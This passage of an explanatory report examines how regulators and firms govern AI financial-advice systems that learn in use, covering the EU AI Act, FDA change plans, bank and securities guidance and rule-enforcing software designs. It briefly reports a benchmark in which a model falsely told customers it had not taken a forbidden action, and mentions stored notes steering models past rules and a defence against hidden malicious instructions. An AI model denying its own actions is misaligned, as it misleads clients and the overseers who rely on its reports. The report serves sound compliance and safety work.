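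The two systems also differ in who gives the approval. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before authorising the device. For credit scoring and insurance pricing, the Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The lender in the example therefore sets its own limits on learning, and an authority may examine them only later.

### Who becomes responsible after a change

Many advisory firms buy a system and then adapt it. Under Article 25, a firm that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens if the firm gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, a bank that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing the model. A firm can also become the provider by putting its own name on someone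 else's high-risk system, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.

The original provider must then give the new one information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly stated that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank should therefore check the supplier's terms before it builds anything, since it may otherwise have to assess a model whose supplier owes it little help.

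Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), identifies gaps in these rules. The Act doesn't appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider. It is also unclear whether an A/B test of an updated high-risk system counts as research or as releasing a modified system. Article 60 allows tests of high-risk systems in real conditions, with safeguards that include a testing plan and participants' informed consent. A firm that moves some clients to a new version without telling them would not meet those requirements.

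The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification but had not published them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Firms that sell high-risk systems should check for them before finalizing their change plans.

### Four layers of change

Schnurr proposes that the guidelines distinguish four layers at which a change can alter a system's risks. They correspond closely to the parts of the retirement assistant:

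| Layer | Examples in the paper | Example in the retirement assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, training on new human feedback | The firm trains the model on advisers' judgements |
| System | New tools or data sources, revised system instructions | An editor adds a new pension guide to the library |
| Safeguards | New filters, different safety thresholds | The firm relaxes the check for missing loss warnings |
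| Organisation | Different human oversight or division of responsibility | The firm halves the number of advisers who handle referrals |

The last row is easy to overlook because no software changes. If half as many advisers handle the same referrals, each case gets less attention, and the assistant's mistakes are more likely to reach clients. The typology is less helpful on memory because Schnurr includes new data sources in the system layer but does not discuss notes that the system writes about its users, even though those notes can change its answers every day.

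Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. In one of the paper's examples, a personnel department uses its supplier's settings page to adjust how the software ranks job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. An advisory firm would be making a similar change if it raised the cap on shares in a client's portfolio from 50% to 60%.

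#### The hospital example

Even an approved change can cause harm outside the system that changed. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses A's estimate to set its alarm threshold, which is stricter for high-risk patients and looser for low-risk ones to avoid false alarms. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

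A's supplier then retrains it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. On its own, this change is probably not a substantial modification. But the suppliers of B and C tested their systems with A's old estimates. Suppose A used to overestimate the risk for an 80-year-old and now correctly puts her in a lower class. C switches to its looser threshold, which its supplier had tested on the younger patients who used to be in that class. The alarm may now sound too late for her, and D may plan to send her home too early, even though nobody has changed B, C or D.

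The example is hypothetical, but the same thing could happen in an advisory firm. Suppose a supplier's tool scores clients' ability to bear losses from 0 to 100, and the firm refers anyone below 40 to an adviser. A more accurate version raises many scores by 10 points. A client who scored 35 now scores 45 and no longer reaches an adviser, although her finances and the referral rule have not changed. The firm should therefore test the whole path from the score to the advice whenever one tool changes. The FDA's impact assessment covers effects on the rest of the manufacturer's device, but a supplier may not know which other companies' systems use its output, so the firm that connects the systems is in the best position to test them together.

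#### Many small updates

Schnurr recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that the rules do not discourage providers from improving their systems. He also suggests that the Commission consider periodic reassessments to check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from lighter rules on updates. CERRE states that the views are the author's own, and the paper's proposed periodic reassessment would add to companies' work. The reassessment is worth adopting because the monthly warnings example shows that a series of acceptable changes can produce an unacceptable result.

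### A change plan for the retirement assistant

The FDA's three parts are a good model for the retirement firm's own plan, although neither the FDA's guidance nor the Act's high-risk rules bind the firm. A short version could look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and the firm would have to justify its own.

#### Description of modifications

The assistant's purpose remains to recommend investments from the approved product list to people saving for retirement. The firm may make five kinds of change:

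| Change | Who makes it | Whom it affects | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a pension figure in the client profile | Software if the scheme's records confirm it, otherwise staff | One client | Calculations use the lower figure until then |
| Raise a client's recorded risk tolerance | An adviser, after the client has seen the possible loss in pounds and confirmed her wish on another day | One client | The cap on shares still depends on her finances |
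| Withdraw an expired library entry | Software | Every client | Software may not write a replacement |
| Replace a tax limit in the library | An editor | Every client | The new figure must match the official source |
| Retrain the model to explain investments more clearly | Engineers, after compliance review | Every client | Twice a year at most, without using clients' ratings or sales figures |

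A device maker would probably treat a corrected pension figure as new input, like a patient's latest blood pressure, and leave it out of the plan. The firm should include such corrections because the software could also store a wrong figure. Approval of the plan covers the procedure for changing figures, so nobody has to approve each figure as a change to the system.

#### Modification protocol

- Data: qualified advisers write the test cases, and the engineers who train the model can't see them. Training examples come only from clients who have consented, and staff remove personal details first.
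- Editing and retraining: every changed figure keeps its source, its date and its previous value. Retraining alters only a small set of added weights, which the firm can remove.
- Release tests: the firm compares each new model with the first approved version and the current one. The new model must give required loss warnings and refer clients to advisers at least as reliably as both, and must not make more unsuitable recommendations. If it fails, staff record the result and keep the current version.
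- Release: the firm tells clients about changes that affect their advice, keeps the previous version ready, and checks complaints and referrals afterwards.

#### Impact assessment

For each change, the firm lists the benefit, the main risk and the test that controls the risk. For example, retraining should make explanations clearer but could weaken warnings, so the release tests count the warnings.

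The firm also has to consider changes in combination. Suppose a client holds 39% of his savings in shares, with a cap of 50% based on what his finances can support. If only his risk tolerance rises, and the portfolio formula now suggests 77%, the cap limits him to 50%, an increase of 11 percentage points. If the only change is that his pension is larger than the firm thought, the cap rises to 65%, but he stays at 39% because he doesn't want more risk. If both happen in the same year, he moves to 65%, an increase of 26 points. The plan could therefore require an adviser to review any client whose share allocation would rise by more than 15 points within a year, whatever the cause.

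The plan's table covers the 58-year-old client's pension correction and her request for more risk. It has no row for her thumbs-down, so the system changes nothing in response.

Any other change, such as looser suitability rules, a new model from the supplier, or a feature that prices annuities, needs a full compliance review. Amendments to the plan also need one, because otherwise the team that wants a change could first amend the plan to allow it. The firm's reviewers would be doing the job that the FDA does for devices while working for the company that profits from the product. They should therefore not report to the team that builds the assistant, and they should keep every approved version of the plan so that a financial regulator can later check what the firm allowed.

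## How financial regulators treat systems that change

The FDA can authorise a list of future changes before a device reaches patients, but financial regulators offer no equivalent for advice software. The firm decides how to approve its own changes, and the regulator judges the results later. Guidance on approving changes comes from bank regulators, who have written about model risk (the risk of loss from a faulty or misused model), and from securities regulators, who have written about automated investment advice. Most of the securities guidance predates advisers built on language models.

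### US bank guidance and what it leaves out

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

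Suppose a large US bank offered the retirement-savings assistant. The guidance would cover some parts of it and not others:

| Part of the assistant | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| The language model that writes the answers | No, because it is generative AI |
| A rule that blocks products missing from the approved list | No, because no theory lies behind it |
| The formula that sets the fraction of savings in shares | Probably, because it applies financial theory to produce a number |
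| A separate classifier that estimates whether an answer lacks a required warning | Probably, because it is AI but doesn't generate text |

The bank could end up validating the filter under the guidance but not the model whose answers the filter checks. It would still need controls for both, because under the same footnote a bank's own risk management should decide how to govern tools the guidance doesn't cover.

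SR 26-2 is not enforceable and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

Under the guidance, a bank should test each covered model against a stated purpose and normally validate it before first use. A bank that needs a model urgently can start using it earlier but should limit its use or monitor it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank should check whether it still performs as clients, products and markets change. The people who challenge the model need to be independent enough to stay objective and senior enough to get it changed. The bank should also compare the model's output with what later happened. This comparison works well for loans, where defaults appear within months or a few years, but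 poorly for advice to a client who will retire in seven years.

The 2011 guidance told banks to validate material changes and to review every model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing of validation instead depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. This spares banks pointless annual reviews of stable formulas, but it also makes it easier for a team that wants to release an update to argue that no validation is due.

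Regulators expect a bank to understand how a supplier's product works and how well it performs, have somebody validate it, and keep monitoring it, even if the supplier keeps its code, data and methods private. If the bank customises the product, it should document and justify the adjustments. An advisory firm that rents a language model would do well to follow these expectations voluntarily.

According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The bulletin gives no date. Such a request only collects comments, so language models will stay outside the guidance until the agencies write new guidance that covers them.

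### When small changes add up

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers, uses a broader definition. Its supervisory statement *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, covers models that inform business decisions, whatever their technology and whether the firm built or bought them. A model's output can be qualitative, so written answers can count as output. The PRA also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that have a material effect on decisions. SS1/23 can therefore apply to both the language model and the rules around it.

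It also covers models that recalibrate themselves by updating their own parameters as new data arrive. Firms usually review material changes thoroughly and minor ones lightly. A self-recalibrating model can make a long series of minor changes and end up far from the version the validators approved, so the firm has to judge the changes together.

The portfolio formula from earlier shows how this can happen. It put 39% of savings in shares when volatility was 18%. Suppose the software re-estimates volatility each month from recent prices, and the estimate falls in equal steps from 18% to 14% during a calm year. The formula now puts 64% in shares. The share allocation rose by less than 3 percentage points each month, so a firm that reviewed only monthly rises of 3 points or more would have reviewed nothing. A client with £200,000 and no cap below 64% would have about £50,000 more in shares,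 although she had not asked to take more risk and nobody had decided that she should.

The same reasoning applies to text, since forty edits to the system instructions can each look harmless but together turn a cautious assistant into a breezy one. The FDA's remedy of comparing each version with the original as well as the previous one works here too.

SS1/23 applies only to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the large investment firms that the PRA supervises, and only if they have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. It would not normally cover a retirement adviser supervised by the FCA, but it could cover a big bank that offered the same assistant.

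Firms have told the Bank of England that AI makes these model-risk principles harder to apply, though few want new rules. The Bank's *FS2/23* (2023) reports that respondents to a discussion paper thought the principles broadly sufficient but saw areas that could be clarified for models with AI characteristics. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at PRA roundtables in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. In similar sessions, chief risk officers discussed how to apply the principles, including how to explain a model's output and monitor the model after release.

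By February 2026 the industry was less comfortable. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that participants said generative and agentic systems were straining traditional validation. Human approval of each output becomes a formality when a system produces thousands a day. Changes to the system are far fewer than its answers, which is a reason to do more of the checking when approving changes.

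### The FCA's work in 2026

The FCA regulates the retirement firm and spent much of 2026 working out how its existing rules apply to AI. In July, the Mills Review looked ahead to 2030 and found the rules broadly sound, but expected them to come under strain as AI systems gain autonomy. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) highlights another of the review's conclusions, that the FCA can't go on supervising firm by firm when many firms depend on the same AI. If a supplier updates a model that fifty advisory firms rent, advice can change at all fifty on the same day, and each firm will see only its own part of the change.

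The review did not lead to a new rule on learning systems. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), two existing regimes stay as they are. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm and to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. A named manager may therefore have to explain why nobody noticed if the retirement assistant gradually stops warning clients about losses.

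#### Good and poor practice

On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing work. The collection has 20 short case studies and covers AI that a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in another product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the collection creates no new requirements.

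Some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Suppose a retirement firm launches an assistant without memory and checks a sample of single answers each week. A year later it adds memory but keeps the same weekly check. The sample still looks fine, because the reviewers see each answer without the stored notes that shaped it.

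The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) says other firms had gaps in their documentation because they had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. One firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. This is a good way to approve a change in style, though the firm should also test whether readers still take in the unwelcome parts. The FCA also found that careful firms keep enough contact with their suppliers to plan for model updates.

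In one of the good examples, a firm kept updating a list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser. Additions to the list usually make the system more cautious, since they send more people to an adviser. Removals deserve a stricter review because they send fewer, especially if somebody proposes them because referrals are expensive.

The FCA also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses. If an editor found a false tax limit in the retirement assistant's library an hour before clients could see it, no client would have lost money, but the firm would have learned that its software could write to the library. Whether such a case is serious enough to report will depend on how the FCA defines "significant".

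#### Agents, and products that become regulated

In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page setting out its expectations for firms, technology companies and social media platforms. According to CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says*, the page appeared shortly after Meta announced the UK launch of Muse, a personal agent that can renew car insurance and make purchases.

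The FCA will assess the services that firms provide through AI agents, "including how they develop over time", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Some products will need authorisation at launch and others may evolve until they need it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The FCA acknowledges that it is hard to determine whether a product needs authorisation when a language model relies on personalised context.

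Memory can turn a system that gives general information into one that gives regulated advice. For example, a budgeting app might have a chatbot that explains in general terms how pensions and share funds work. Its maker has no permission to give advice and, at launch, needs none. The maker then switches on memory, without adding an advice feature or changing the model's weights. After three months the chatbot has stored that a user is 58, has £200,000 saved and dislikes losses. When she asks about a particular fund, it tells her that the fund would suit someone in her position. That is probably a personal recommendation, and the maker may be giving regulated advice without authorisation.

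Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulatory boundary may eventually need to move, because tools that give only general information are currently unregulated. He considered this a question for Parliament. For now, a company that adds memory to an unregulated chatbot should check what the chatbot tells people who have used it for months, as well as what it tells new users.

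### Firms check more before release than after

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of firms' use of AI on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the two surveys covered different populations. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, so they describe those firms and not the whole sector.

Legal 500 reports that 80% of these firms had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

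Firms' controls were weaker after release. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval, reviews before deployment and supplier checks were widespread, while ongoing monitoring, periodic review and tests for information leaks were much less common. That balance suits a product that doesn't change after approval, but a system that learns from clients changes every day, so most of what can go wrong happens after the review before deployment.

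Firms also know less about the systems they buy than about those they build. For systems built in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. Outside systems made up 39% of the AI systems reported and 53% of those firms considered most important. For the most important ones, 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The three largest model providers accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with such providers, which supports Mills's worry about shared dependencies.

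Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the terms that firms now negotiate with suppliers, but the retirement firm can't learn from a contract how an update affects warnings about pension losses.

### Rules written for automated investment advice

Long before language models, regulators had to deal with "robo-advisers", websites that turn a questionnaire into a portfolio. Their guidance on these sites directly addresses changes to the algorithm, so on that subject it is more useful to the retirement firm than anything the bank regulators have written.

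The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gives the most complete list of duties in its guidelines on suitability. A firm that uses automated tools should document the purpose, scope and design of its algorithms, including any decision trees or rules. It should have a written test strategy and keep the results. It needs procedures for managing and recording every change to an algorithm and for preventing unauthorised access. It should update the algorithm when markets or the law change, and be able to detect errors and suspend advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. Someone inside the firm has to sign off that it has taken all these steps. These duties apply even though ordinary investment advice is not high-risk under the EU AI Act. After Brexit, the FCA asked UK firms to keep applying the ESMA guidelines then in force where they remained relevant. Those were the 2018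 guidelines, which contain much the same list, so they are a sensible standard for the retirement firm.

Australia's regulator, ASIC, published similar expectations in 2016 in Regulatory Guide 255. The guide adds that a firm should be able to reconstruct past changes to its algorithms, which it will need to do if a client complains about old advice. ASIC also expects at least one person in the business to understand the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms, though not the computer code. A firm can meet that standard for its suitability rules and portfolio formula but not for the billions of weights in a language model, which is another reason to keep the rules and formula outside the model.

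The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2018 guidelines on digital advisory services make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing the tool that clients use. Under these guidelines, firms should test the algorithm before launch and whenever they change it, and have qualified people check samples of the advice. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has had similar guidelines for online platforms in force since 2019. It expects people with suitable expertise to supervise how a firm designs, tests and modifies its algorithms.

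In November 2024, Hong Kong's SFC also issued a circular on language models that classed investment recommendations as a high-risk use and told firms to have a person check the model's output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. This check would catch an error like the false tax limit, but it would be less effective against gradual change, because a reviewer who reads one answer at a time can't see that warnings have become 20% shorter since the spring.

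Two North American texts are more recent and less specific. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. In it, FINRA suggests that firms using generative AI store prompts and outputs, and record which version of a model they used and when. For a system with memory, that record is incomplete unless the firm also keeps the notes, instructions and library passages that went into each answer. FINRA also warns that an agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors. The SEC tried to address a similar problem in its withdrawn proposal on predictive analytics.

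Canada's securities regulators published Staff Notice 11-348 in December 2024. Its definition of an AI system allows for differences in how much systems adapt after deployment. The notice explains how existing securities law applies to AI, but it adds no procedure for approving what a system learns.

| Text | What counts as a change | Who must approve it | Does it address learning in use? | Does it bind? |
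|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Not defined | No named role, but reviewers need independence and standing | No, and it excludes generative AI | No |
| PRA, SS1/23 | Changes to a model, including small recalibrations that add up | The firm's own approvers, with independent validation | Yes, for models that recalibrate themselves | Supervisors expect covered firms to follow it |
| FCA, good and poor practice | Not defined, but includes suppliers' updates | No named role, but senior managers are accountable | Indirectly, through monitoring that keeps up with changes | The examples don't, but the rules behind them do |
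| ESMA, suitability guidelines | Any change to an algorithm | Internal sign-off | No | Firms must make every effort to comply |
| ASIC, Regulatory Guide 255 | Any change to an algorithm | The firm, through its own change process | No | It explains binding licence duties |
| Singapore, digital advice guidelines | Any change to an algorithm | The firm, under board and senior management oversight | No | No, but departures can affect the regulator's view of the firm |
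| Hong Kong, online platform guidelines | Any modification of an algorithm | The firm, under expert supervision | No | They lack the force of law, but a breach can count against a firm's licence |
| FINRA, 2026 oversight report | Not defined | No named role | Only in its warning about rewards | The report doesn't, but FINRA's supervision rules do |
| Canada, Staff Notice 11-348 | Not defined | No named role | It notes that systems can adapt after deployment | It adds no duties to existing law |

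The texts on automated advice assume that a person changes the algorithm and that everyone can tell when it changes. Those assumptions held when the system was a questionnaire and a formula, but they don't hold for the retirement assistant if software can rewrite its instructions or library.

A change should count as a change to the algorithm if it can alter recommendations to clients other than the one who prompted it. Under this test, the 58-year-old client's new pension figure is only information about her, and so is her request for more risk once an adviser has confirmed it. But if her thumbs-down leads software to add "keep warnings short" to the instructions for everyone, the algorithm has changed, and the firm needs to record, test and sign off the change before the next client asks a question. Counting only the program code and the model's weights as the algorithm would defeat the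 purpose of the guidelines, because the firm could let software rewrite the system's instructions every night without any sign-off. Counting all stored text would go too far, because the firm would have to sign off each client's corrected pension figure as a new algorithm.

This test is too lenient for conversation memory. A note about one client affects only her, so it would never count as a change to the algorithm. But the program that writes the notes affects every client, so the firm should treat it, including its instructions on what to store and what to leave out, as part of the algorithm and sign off every change to it.

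## Building the separation into the software

A firm's suitability rules are safer in ordinary program code that the model can call but can't edit. If they exist only as text in the model's input, a stored note or a persistent client can lead the model to disregard them, even if every change to the rules requires sign-off. With the rules in code, the model gathers facts and explains results, and the code determines what the assistant may recommend.

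### Rules outside the model

In the retirement assistant, a recommendation would take six steps:

1. The model asks the client about her circumstances and enters her answers in named fields, such as her yearly pension and retirement date.
2. The software shows her the completed fields, and she confirms or corrects them.
3. Program code calculates how much she may hold in shares and removes any investment that is not on the approved product list.
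4. The code attaches the required disclosures, in wording that compliance reviewers have approved.
5. The model explains the result in plain language.
6. A separate check compares the explanation with the result before the client sees either.

She can change the facts that go into the third step but not the calculation, however often she asks.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, tested a similar design at IBM. A language model first translated each written policy into formal logic. For every question, a model then extracted the facts, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from logical statements) applied the rules. On 300 questions about airline baggage fees, the three larger models got 94% to 100% right this way. When they read the policy and answered without the solver, they got at most 38% right.

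With the solver, all four models scored only 31% on income tax, although none exceeded 10% without it. Their scores were identical at each level of difficulty, so the errors probably came from the translated rules, and the researchers admit that some of these had gaps. Code applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, so experts have to check the translation. The solver also gave no clear advantage on workplace-conduct rules, where the hard part was judging what a message meant. A firm can write a cap on shares into code, but not the judgment of whether a client has understood what she might lose.

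### How reliably models follow written policies

The easier alternative is to put the rules in the system instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Several benchmarks from 2026 measured how well this works.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law, and tested four models on 156 cases in each of five software set-ups. Averaged over the models, the set-ups handled 87% to 92% of cases correctly. The models almost always did things in the right order, such as checking a caller's identity before revealing a balance. Most failures involved dates. On the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, no set-up got more than 71% of cases right. Having a second copy of the model review each action cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases overall but made no difference to the 14-day rule, probably because the reviewer also miscounted the days,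 an error that ordinary code avoids.

Adding eighty harmless notes about the customer's history to the model's memory raised violations slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1%. In 26% of violations, the model falsely told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. Somebody who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal, so a firm should also check the log of actions. These were mid-sized models with their reasoning modes switched off, and stronger ones may do better.

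Models are worse at following a required procedure than at reaching the right result. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. The models reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but in only 13.8% did they also follow the required process. For example, a model might file a customer's dispute correctly without giving her a legally required notice. One failed requirement was enough to fail a run, and a language model judged some of the requirements.

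By default, the models in this benchmark could only draft an action, which the surrounding software submitted once the customer had confirmed its details. This guarantees her confirmation but not the legal notice, so the retirement assistant's code should attach disclosures itself.

Exceptions are another weakness, and UK pension rules have many. For example, the lower contribution limit for savers who draw a flexible income doesn't apply to those who have taken only tax-free cash. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to read a policy and list every rule that a conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when they had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. One missing or extra rule made a list wrong, so these figures understate how many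 individual rules the model judged correctly.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on nested exceptions in an invented law on spacecraft. In March 2026 the model answered 61 of 68 questions correctly. The researchers repeated each of the seven missed questions ten times, and all 70 answers were wrong. More detailed instructions reduced wrongly refused exemptions from seven to four but led the model to grant 20 that it should have refused. By April most of the original errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An unannounced change could also make a model worse.

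Simpson and colleagues sell a rules engine, which matched the expected answers in all 225 of their scenarios. This result mainly shows that the engine applied the rules as they had written them. On 20 harder insurance cases, one of the four language-model configurations they tested also got every answer right.

Code can't easily check every rule. As *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out, many company rules concern the conversation itself, such as whether the agent offered insurance and recorded the reply. Software that inspects only the final booking can't detect a missing offer. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turned each policy into a map of required steps. After each message from the user, a second model consulted the map and told the agent what remained to be done. This raised the agent's average score for completing a task correctly in all four attempts from 0.42 to 0.62. The method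 is a useful addition for procedures, but too unreliable to enforce a limit on a client's losses.

### Intuit's tax software and its leaks

The US company Intuit separates calculation from explanation in TurboTax, its tax-filing software. Intuit engineer Jaspreet Singh describes the design in AI Engineer's talk *How Intuit uses LLMs to explain taxes to millions of taxpayers* (2025). Taxpayers enter their details, a conventional program called the Tax Knowledge Engine calculates the result, and a language model explains it. Tax experts write the instructions for these explanations, and other models check the output for invented numbers. According to Entrepreneur's *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, Intuit vice president Keela Robison said the company keeps language models out of the calculation because they could not process taxes, "certainly not complicated taxes".

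This design can still give a client bad advice if the wrong facts go in. In one of Nair and colleagues' tests, a small model copied business receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, and the solver applied its rules to that figure and produced a result that was off by $1,956. TurboTax reduces this risk by having people type figures into forms. An assistant that picks figures out of a conversation is more exposed to such errors. If it recorded the retirement client's £9,000 pension as £9,900, a plausibility check would probably accept it, but the client might notice the error when she confirmed the fields.

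The system can also produce a misleading explanation. Someone in Singh's audience asked what would happen if the engine produced $11,235 and the model wrote $11,100. Singh said the checking models look for such errors but did not say how many they catch. The firm can prevent this particular error by having code insert the figures into the text.

It is harder to stop a model from misleading people with correct figures. Suppose the retirement assistant's code calculates that a 30% fall in share prices would cost the client £46,000, and the model tells her that "in a rare bad year" she might see "a temporary dip of £46,000". The calculation supports the figure, but not "rare" or "temporary". The firm should therefore put the loss warning in fixed text and test what the model says around it. Intuit has published little evidence on this. Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently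 file taxes with federal tax explainers*, a supplier's case study, reports higher helpfulness ratings and more completed filings, but neither measures whether the explanations were accurate.

TurboTax also answers open-ended questions with a model that works from retrieved tax documents, and these questions bypass the calculation. When a Washington Post columnist tested such answers in 2024, TurboTax's assistant responded to a question about tax credits for a new air conditioner with information about educational expenses, according to Accounting Today's *Intuit, H&R Block tax AIs critiqued on accuracy*. The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication, reports that he found the chatbots from TurboTax and its rival H&R Block unhelpful or wrong as much as half the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an advisory firm still needs to prevent the same bypass. If an open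 question calls for a personal recommendation, the software should send it through the coded rules, or to a human adviser if no rule covers it.

### A screening agent and a physician

A second model can screen what the first one writes. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combined such a screen with human approval. One agent interviewed the patient about symptoms and medical history. A screening agent read each reply before the patient saw it and revised it up to three times if it contained a diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient. A third agent then wrote a case note with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message. An experienced physician could edit these before either sending the message or arranging a follow-up consultation.

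Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with the AI system, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to leave the advice to the overseeing physician.

| | AI system | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI model | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
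| Messages that the overseeing physician accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Overseeing a case took the physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The comparison probably understates what the clinicians can do, because they worked under unfamiliar restrictions.

Despite the screening agent, the AI system gave individual advice in 10% of interviews. An advisory firm could not accept that rate for unapproved recommendations. Physicians' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of the AI system's cases, and made it worse in 21.7%. The physician's approval still kept a licensed person responsible for what the patient was told.

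A firm can train the screening model on material from the firm's own field. *FinGuard* reports that its small model outperformed much larger general models on its own test of Chinese financial rules. The method also worked on institutions' internal policies that the model had not seen in training, but the paper does not test it on other countries' rules.

A screen written in code is more predictable but catches only what its programmers anticipated. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, used one that blocked any answer without a citation to a financial rule and sent the question to a human. In a trial with a simple test program on 12 tasks, the screen helped cut unsafe actions from 33% to 8%. In two later trials with a language model, it never intervened, because the model cited some rule in every answer it gave.

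### Labels and write permissions

All these checks protect one answer at a time. To control what the system learns, the firm also has to check every attempt to store something. It can do this by labelling each item from a conversation with its source, the client it concerns and its type, and letting the labels decide where the item may go:

```
save(item, session):
    item.client = session.client      # from the login
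    item.source = sender_of(item)     # client, document, staff or software
    item.type   = classify(item)      # fact, preference, style or rating

    rule = permissions[item.source, item.type]
    if there is no rule:          refuse the item
    else if rule needs a check:   hold the item until the check succeeds
    else:                         write it to rule.store for item.client only
    log the item and the decision
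```

The retirement client's pension figure is labelled "client" and "fact". The permission list allows it into her profile, but only after a check against the pension scheme's records. Her wish for more risk is a preference, so the software holds it for an adviser. Her request for larger type is a matter of style, so it can go straight into her conversation memory. Her thumbs-down is a rating, which goes into a log that staff read.

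The permission list gives conversations no write access to the document library, the instructions or the suitability rules. Staff change those through a separate program that publishes only what has passed the approval queue. A mislabelled item can therefore corrupt one client's records, but it can't affect the advice given to other clients.

Ordinary code should set the source and the client, because it has a record of who is logged in and who sent each message. The type is less certain because a model may have to assign it, and the model could label "shares always recover" as a fact. The statement would still not fit in the profile, which has fields only for the client's circumstances.

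The software must also keep labels when it rewrites the labelled text. Suppose a program condenses 200 conversations into the lesson "keep warnings short". If the software labels the lesson as its own work, a client's dislike of warnings can reach the instructions with a more trusted label. The lesson should keep the label "client", because it came from clients. Zhan and colleagues' method does this by labelling each memory with its original sender. CaMeL, a 2025 defence against malicious instructions hidden in documents, applies the same principle to an agent's actions. It records where each piece of data came from, and code checks that record before the agent can use the data in an action.

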